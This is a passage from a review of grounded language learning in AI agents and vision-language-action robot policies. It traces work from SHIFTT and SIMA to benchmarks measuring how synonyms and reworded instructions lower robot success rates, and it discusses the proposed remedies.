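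McClelland and colleagues also cited experiments showing that people combine words with what they see as they listen. On hearing "The man will drink", people look at a full wine glass, and on hearing "The man drank", they look at an empty beer glass. Models trained only on text lack this visual information. McClelland and colleagues therefore thought that language models should be connected to vision, action and a memory for past events. They expected an understanding of concrete situations to be the basis for understanding abstract ones.

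They claimed that the knowledge a model gets from text is useful but incomplete without experience. They credited text-trained vectors with helping a model handle a rare word such as "settee" through its similarity to "couch", which is how SHIFTT was meant to work.

Part of their evidence came from an earlier agent in a virtual room. The agent learned to lift 20 objects but practised putting only ten of them in a particular place. When told to put the other ten there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. An agent in a flat grid world and a network that saw only single images generalised much worse. These results support the view that rich experience helps a network recombine what it has learned, but they don't show that a text-trained model lacks understanding. For that claim, McClelland and colleagues relied partly on the failures of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that later models have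 far surpassed.

Abramson and colleagues acknowledged the "dramatic progress" that had come from training on text, but wrote that modelling text "does not satisfy our goal of integrating perception, motor behaviour and language". This describes their goal and leaves open how much of its language an agent could learn from text first.

### The return of pretrained language models

Hill returned to text-trained models in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021), which connected one to images. He was the paper's last author. The team started with a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained a separate visual network to convert each image into two vectors of the same length as the model's word vectors. The language model received these vectors as the start of a text and had to continue with the image's caption. The team used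 errors in the caption to adjust only the visual network and kept the language model's weights frozen.

This allowed the researchers to make a comparison missing from the SHIFTT paper. After training the system on about three million captioned images, they asked it questions about new images, a task it had not been trained on. It answered 29.5% correctly with the frozen language model and 24.0% when they fine-tuned the language model on the captions. A version trained from scratch answered none correctly. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attributed the harm from fine-tuning to the small amount of caption data relative to the text used in pretraining. Hill had given a similar reason for freezing BERT.

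The result supports that reasoning, but the system produces words rather than movements. Much of the score also came from guessing likely answers from the question, since a version trained with blacked-out images still scored 26.2%.

The system could also learn new words without any change to its weights, but only weakly. The researchers showed it pictures of two kinds of object labelled with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", then asked it to name the object in another picture. With five different examples of each kind, it was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With five invented words, it did no better than chance.

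DeepMind then moved its agents from the playhouse into commercial video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent called SIMA. Hill, Harley and Wong were again among the authors. SIMA learned from people's gameplay in more than ten 3D environments, including MIA's house. It received the screen image and an instruction in ordinary language, and controlled a keyboard and mouse. To help it see, its builders fine-tuned pretrained video models on the games. They also repeated the grounding argument that language helps an agent learn about its surroundings, and that experience of those surroundings should improve its grasp of language.

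SIMA followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire", but it could not reply and often failed on unfamiliar ones. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), is a version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's pretrained model for text and images, fine-tuned to write keyboard and mouse commands as text. The same network interprets the instruction and the screen, reasons, generates replies to the player and acts. This makes it a vision-language-action model, a design also common in robotics.

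Its developers trained Gemini on gameplay mixed with data like that used in the model's original training, rather than freezing its weights. They found this mixture crucial for preserving the model's dialogue and reasoning. Freezing is therefore only one way to keep knowledge from text while an agent learns to act.

Shared authors are not enough evidence to trace these systems back to SHIFTT. The 2021 paper on frozen language models does not cite it. In their history of the field, the SIMA 2 developers credit the use of pretrained word and sentence vectors in agents to other work, published between 2018 and 2022. SHIFTT's documented link is to the playroom agents and MIA, whose papers cite it, although those agents learned their words from scratch.

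SIMA 2 also reduces the need for programmed rewards and human play. Most of its gameplay data still comes from recordings of people, but in a new environment, one Gemini model can propose tasks and another can score the agent's attempts. The agent can therefore practise without a hand-written reward function or recorded demonstrations. The scoring model can make mistakes, and an agent trained on its scores may learn them, just as it would learn the faults of a badly written reward function.

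## Whether synonyms still break robot policies

Robotics moved similarly from separate text encoders to pretrained models that output actions. In the same month as the SHIFTT paper, Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, trained a simulated robot arm by imitation and used a pretrained language model to encode its instructions. They reported that the arm could follow thousands of synonym instructions, in 16 languages, without new demonstrations. Three years later, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, cited this paper and the SHIFTT paper as examples of using a pretrained model to encode instructions. They instead trained an entire vision-language model, which already connected images with text, to write robot movements as strings of numbers. They called this a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Some later VLAs, such as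 Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, add a smaller network called an action expert, which turns the large model's internal vectors into continuous movements.

The pretrained part of a VLA has learned from far more text than BERT, and from images as well, so it should understand the word "cooktop". The arm may still not go to the stove. Hill and his co-authors raised the same issue in 2020 when they asked whether their agent would act correctly on a synonym that its language model understood.

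### How much rewording costs

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tabletop tasks. Its standard test repeats the training instructions word for word, so it resembles SHIFTT's test on template commands. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took ten of the tasks and changed only the instructions, producing 4,092 new wordings. All ten tasks start from the same arrangement of objects, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

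| Policy | Training wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more training tasks | 96.1 | 63.7 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 |
| π0.5, vision-language model frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 |

Success fell most when instructions renamed objects. It was 20 to 51 points lower with a synonym, such as "range" for "stove", than with the original noun. Indirect requests also lowered average success, from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% with questions and hints, such as "The stove is still off". Kim and colleagues suggested that verbs matter less because there are few things a robot can do with a stove. They also noted that robot training data often use a single name for each object, as SHIFTT's templates did. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks made almost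 no difference.

The losses in the table run from 23 to 52 points. SHIFTT's best agent lost 28 points when synonyms replaced both nouns, but this similarity means little because the training and tests differed. The SHIFTT agent practised for millions of episodes with randomly placed objects and learned from reward, while the LIBERO policies imitated a limited set of demonstrations. Random choices of object would score 17% in the SHIFTT test, whereas random choices among the ten LIBERO tasks would score about 10% at best. The SHIFTT test replaced only nouns, and *LIBERO-Para* includes hints that a person might not take as a command. Hill and colleagues also compared their agent with one that had no text training. All seven robot policies use pretrained models, so their scores cannot show how much worse they would do without one.

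Scores on the standard test don't show these differences. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six publicly released robot policies three times each. Their average scores differed by at most 1.6 points on standard LIBERO but by up to 31 points on the reworded instructions. Success rates also fell by 30–50% when Dong, Han and colleagues translated LIBERO's instructions into ten languages (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026). Lynch and Sermanet's result in 16 languages therefore does not carry over to VLAs in general, although the tasks and policies were different.

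### Changing one word

*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) looked for the smallest changes in wording that make a policy fail. Watts and Cui used a version of π0.5 that its developers had fine-tuned on some of the LIBERO tasks. A language model reworded the instructions, and the researchers tested each rewording from 50 starting arrangements. They then compared instructions that differed by a single edit, and counted a difference in success rate as a swing if it was at least 18 percentage points and statistically significant (p < 0.05).

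The robot turned on a stove in 100% of episodes when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's score by 56 points. The same replacement lowered the older π0's score by 19 points in a different set of simulated tasks, even though its training had included rephrased instructions. Some effects had nothing to do with meaning. For example, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the score by 44 points.

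A general noun can also fail because it fits several objects, as "toy" did in SHIFTT's put task. Watts and Cui removed eight of the 23 significant sets of phrases for π0.5 because the losing phrase in each was ambiguous. The remaining swings are therefore less likely to come from unclear instructions.

Swings appeared in 44% of the tested pairs on tasks used in fine-tuning, but in only 5% on other LIBERO tasks. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a threshold of p < 0.05 would let through about 5% of pairs by chance. There is little sign, then, that single words mattered on the other tasks. Convoluted requests lowered success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on the others. Watts and Cui suggested that the policy uses language only where it was trained to.

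Their remedy changes the instruction and leaves the policy as it is. First, they score many phrasings of some practice tasks. A large language model uses the scores to write a list of rules, such as keeping the word "plate" and never using "dish". Another language model then follows these rules to rewrite each new instruction once, before the robot moves. Marzoev and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2020, which translates human sentences into templates and also handles synonyms outside the trained policy.

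Watts and Cui tested the rules with π0.5 on tasks that weren't used to write them. On ordinary rephrasings of ten fine-tuned tasks, the rules raised average success from 93.6% to 97.8%, eliminating about two-thirds of the failures. Much of the gain came from replacing a few words. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the roughly nine test phrases that contained them. The rules did not help on ten tasks outside the fine-tuning set.

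For π0, the researchers also collected requests from 37 people who had watched videos of the tasks, and they kept the typing errors. These requests are the closest match in these robot studies to SHIFTT's natural instructions. The policy succeeded in 23% of episodes with these requests, and the rules raised this to about 28%. It succeeded in only 36% even with the standard instructions, so wording was one of several problems.

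### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy that ignores its instruction will also be unaffected by synonyms. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the command to put salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements and still reached for the salad dressing. They concluded that much of the apparent robustness to rewording came from memorised movements.

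In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with ten policies. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, less than most of the visual and physical changes they tried. They then gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success on one group of LIBERO tasks hardly changed. In another test, they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero because the robot usually carried on with the original task.

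Imitation learning can produce this behaviour without any fault in the language model. If each scene in the training data goes with only one task, the scene already reveals which task to perform. The probability p of the demonstrated action a then depends on the observation o but not on the instruction l:

p(a | o, l) = p(a | o).

A policy that ignores the instruction l can then fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses it. SHIFTT's simulator avoided this by choosing the target object at random in each episode, so an agent that ignored the instruction could only guess the target.

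How much a policy ignores its instructions therefore depends on the policy and the tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares two policies on LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks in which the layout predicts what to do. With unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97–100% of episodes, while π0.5 fell to 62–72%. The difference in tasks also explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded instructions across LIBERO, but 33 in *LIBERO-Para*, where the scene gives no clue to the task.

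### Choosing an object and completing the task

Where a robot goes before it fails can help show whether its policy understood a synonym. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, recorded this for GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia whose vision-language model stayed frozen during fine-tuning on LIBERO. They used two tasks in the same scene, which has one black bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. Each task's instruction tells the robot to put one of the bowls on a plate, and only the landmark word identifies which bowl to take.

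The researchers counted a bowl as chosen when the gripper came within 10 cm of it. In the cabinet task, the robot reached the right bowl and completed the task in all 50 episodes with the original word. With five synonyms absent from the training instructions, such as "dresser" and "sideboard", it reached the right bowl in 223 of 250 episodes but completed the task in only 169. With made-up words, it reached the right bowl in 4 of 150 episodes. With "hob", a synonym for "stove", the robot went to the other bowl in all 50 episodes.

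These controls show that the robot did not ignore the landmark word. It responded to the meaning of words that its earlier instructions had never contained, yet the unfamiliar wording still disturbed its later movements. Of the 81 failed synonym episodes, 54 had reached the right bowl and none had reached the wrong one. The gap between reaching the right bowl and completing the task was smaller in the stove task, where 237 of 250 episodes reached the right bowl and 225 were completed.

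The result did not hold in a third task, where the robot had to take the bowl next to a ramekin, a small baking dish. It completed 13% of episodes when "ramekin" was replaced with synonyms, but 71% when it was replaced with made-up words. Kurihara and Sunamoto took this as evidence that the robot was not responding to meaning in that task, and limited their conclusions to the stove and cabinet tasks.

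Kim and colleagues had interpreted the failures in their own study differently. They averaged the paths of successful episodes and measured how far each failed path was from that average. Between 80% and 96% of failures were further away than any success, which they took to mean that the robot had misidentified the task. But path distance measures the robot's choice only indirectly, because a robot that reaches the right bowl and then wanders off may also end up far from the average path. The two studies also used different policies and tasks, so both kinds of failure may occur.

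### Between the language model and the movements

GR00T N1.7 passes the output of its vision-language model through a small network, the connector, to the part that generates movements. In episodes with the original instruction, Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced only the vectors for the landmark word with those for the other landmark. When they did this before the connector, the robot went to the other bowl in all 50 episodes of each task. When they did it after the connector, the robot changed its choice in only one of 100 episodes. By then, information about the landmark had spread to the vectors for the image and the other words, and the researchers had to replace at least two of the three groups of vectors (landmark word, image and other words) to redirect the robot in most episodes.

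For the five synonyms with the lowest completion rates across both tasks, replacing the synonym's vectors before the connector with those of the original word raised completions from 158 to 244 of 250. Intervening at that point works, but the fault could still originate elsewhere.

A more practical fix was to vary the words in the training instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on the same demonstrations but alternated "wooden cabinet" with "chest of drawers", and varied the word for the landmark in two other tasks. On four cabinet synonyms that this training had left out, completion rose to 98.5–100% in three training runs, compared with 61.5–65% after fine-tuning on the original instructions. Varying the verbs had little effect. Training only the connector on the varied landmark words worked almost as well as training the whole action-generating part. A little variety in the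 training words thus helped the policy handle other words, much as typo noise had helped the SHIFTT agent with synonyms.

The repair also biased the policy towards the bowl on the cabinet when it could not interpret the landmark. That bias can't explain the whole improvement, because the policy completed the cabinet task in only 10 to 15 of 50 episodes when given a made-up word. But the repair's main test used the cabinet task, which the bias favours.

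Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, had found a related problem in other policies in August. They gave each policy a reworded instruction and compared the movements it predicted with those it predicted in the same scene for the original instructions of all ten tasks. The closest match was the correct task in 94% of cases for π0.5 and 68% for VLA-Adapter, compared with 10% expected by chance. Most rewordings therefore kept enough information to identify the task, even though VLA-Adapter completed fewer than half of its reworded episodes.

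In VLA-Adapter, Yin and Zhang then replaced the language model's output for a reworded instruction with its output for the original, just before the last block of the action policy. Success rose from 60% to 96%. They concluded that the language model preserves task information but the action policy mishandles it. The replacement alone can't prove this, because it brings in a fresh copy of the correct information. In a more telling test, they used eight tasks to estimate how rewording typically shifts the vectors, then removed that shift in two other tasks. This gave the policy no information about the right task, yet success rose from 55% to 90% in a sample of only 20 episodes.

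Their remedy is close to SHIFTT's design. They encoded the instruction with T5, a frozen text-trained model that does not see the image, and trained a new action policy to combine T5's output with vision. VLA-Adapter's own language model always received the same neutral sentence instead of the instruction. Success on reworded instructions rose from 47% to 71%, even though training included no reworded instructions. When the researchers added T5 but still gave the instruction to VLA-Adapter's language model, success stayed at 47%. π0.5 gained only two points from a version of the method, perhaps because it already handled rewording better.

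### Freezing and fine-tuning in robot policies

Hill and colleagues froze BERT so that training on a few templates would not damage its knowledge of other words. In VLAs, freezing has not been enough, and it has not always been workable. VLA-Adapter was designed to need little fine-tuning of its pretrained model, yet it lost 52 points in Kim and colleagues' test. They also compared two ways of adapting π0.5. When they froze the vision-language model and fine-tuned only the action expert, the policy kept half of its original success rate under rewording. When they fine-tuned everything, the original success rate was much higher, and the policy kept 73% of it.

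The frozen version failed while staying close to a successful path in 12.5% of its episodes with reworded instructions, compared with 2.4% for the fully fine-tuned version. Kim and colleagues suggested that the frozen model may have identified the task, but the action expert failed to carry it out precisely.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that freezing hurt performance even more on real robots at Physical Intelligence. When they froze a vision-language model with no robot training and trained only the new parts, the policy scored 0%. They argued that such a model's internal vectors lack the information a robot needs for precise control. This does not directly contradict Hill's choice, because SHIFTT froze only the text encoder and trained its visual network for the task, whereas freezing a vision-language model also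 freezes its vision. Yin and Zhang's frozen T5, which helped, is the closer comparison.

Driess and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning also made policies worse at going for the object named in the instruction. An action expert starts with random weights, and its early errors send large, unhelpful corrections back into the pretrained model. Driess and colleagues' solution, knowledge insulation, blocks those corrections. The pretrained model still learns about robots, but through a separate task in which it predicts movements as text-like symbols. It also continues to be trained on ordinary images and text, as SIMA 2's model was.

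Blocking the corrections improved how well robots followed instructions, and training on ordinary images and text was especially important for objects absent from the robot training. These tests measured whether the robot went after the named object. They did not systematically vary synonyms. Driess and colleagues called instruction following "still far from perfect" and thought regularities in the training data probably still led the model to ignore some instructions. Protecting the pretrained model cannot remove those regularities, because they come from the demonstrations.
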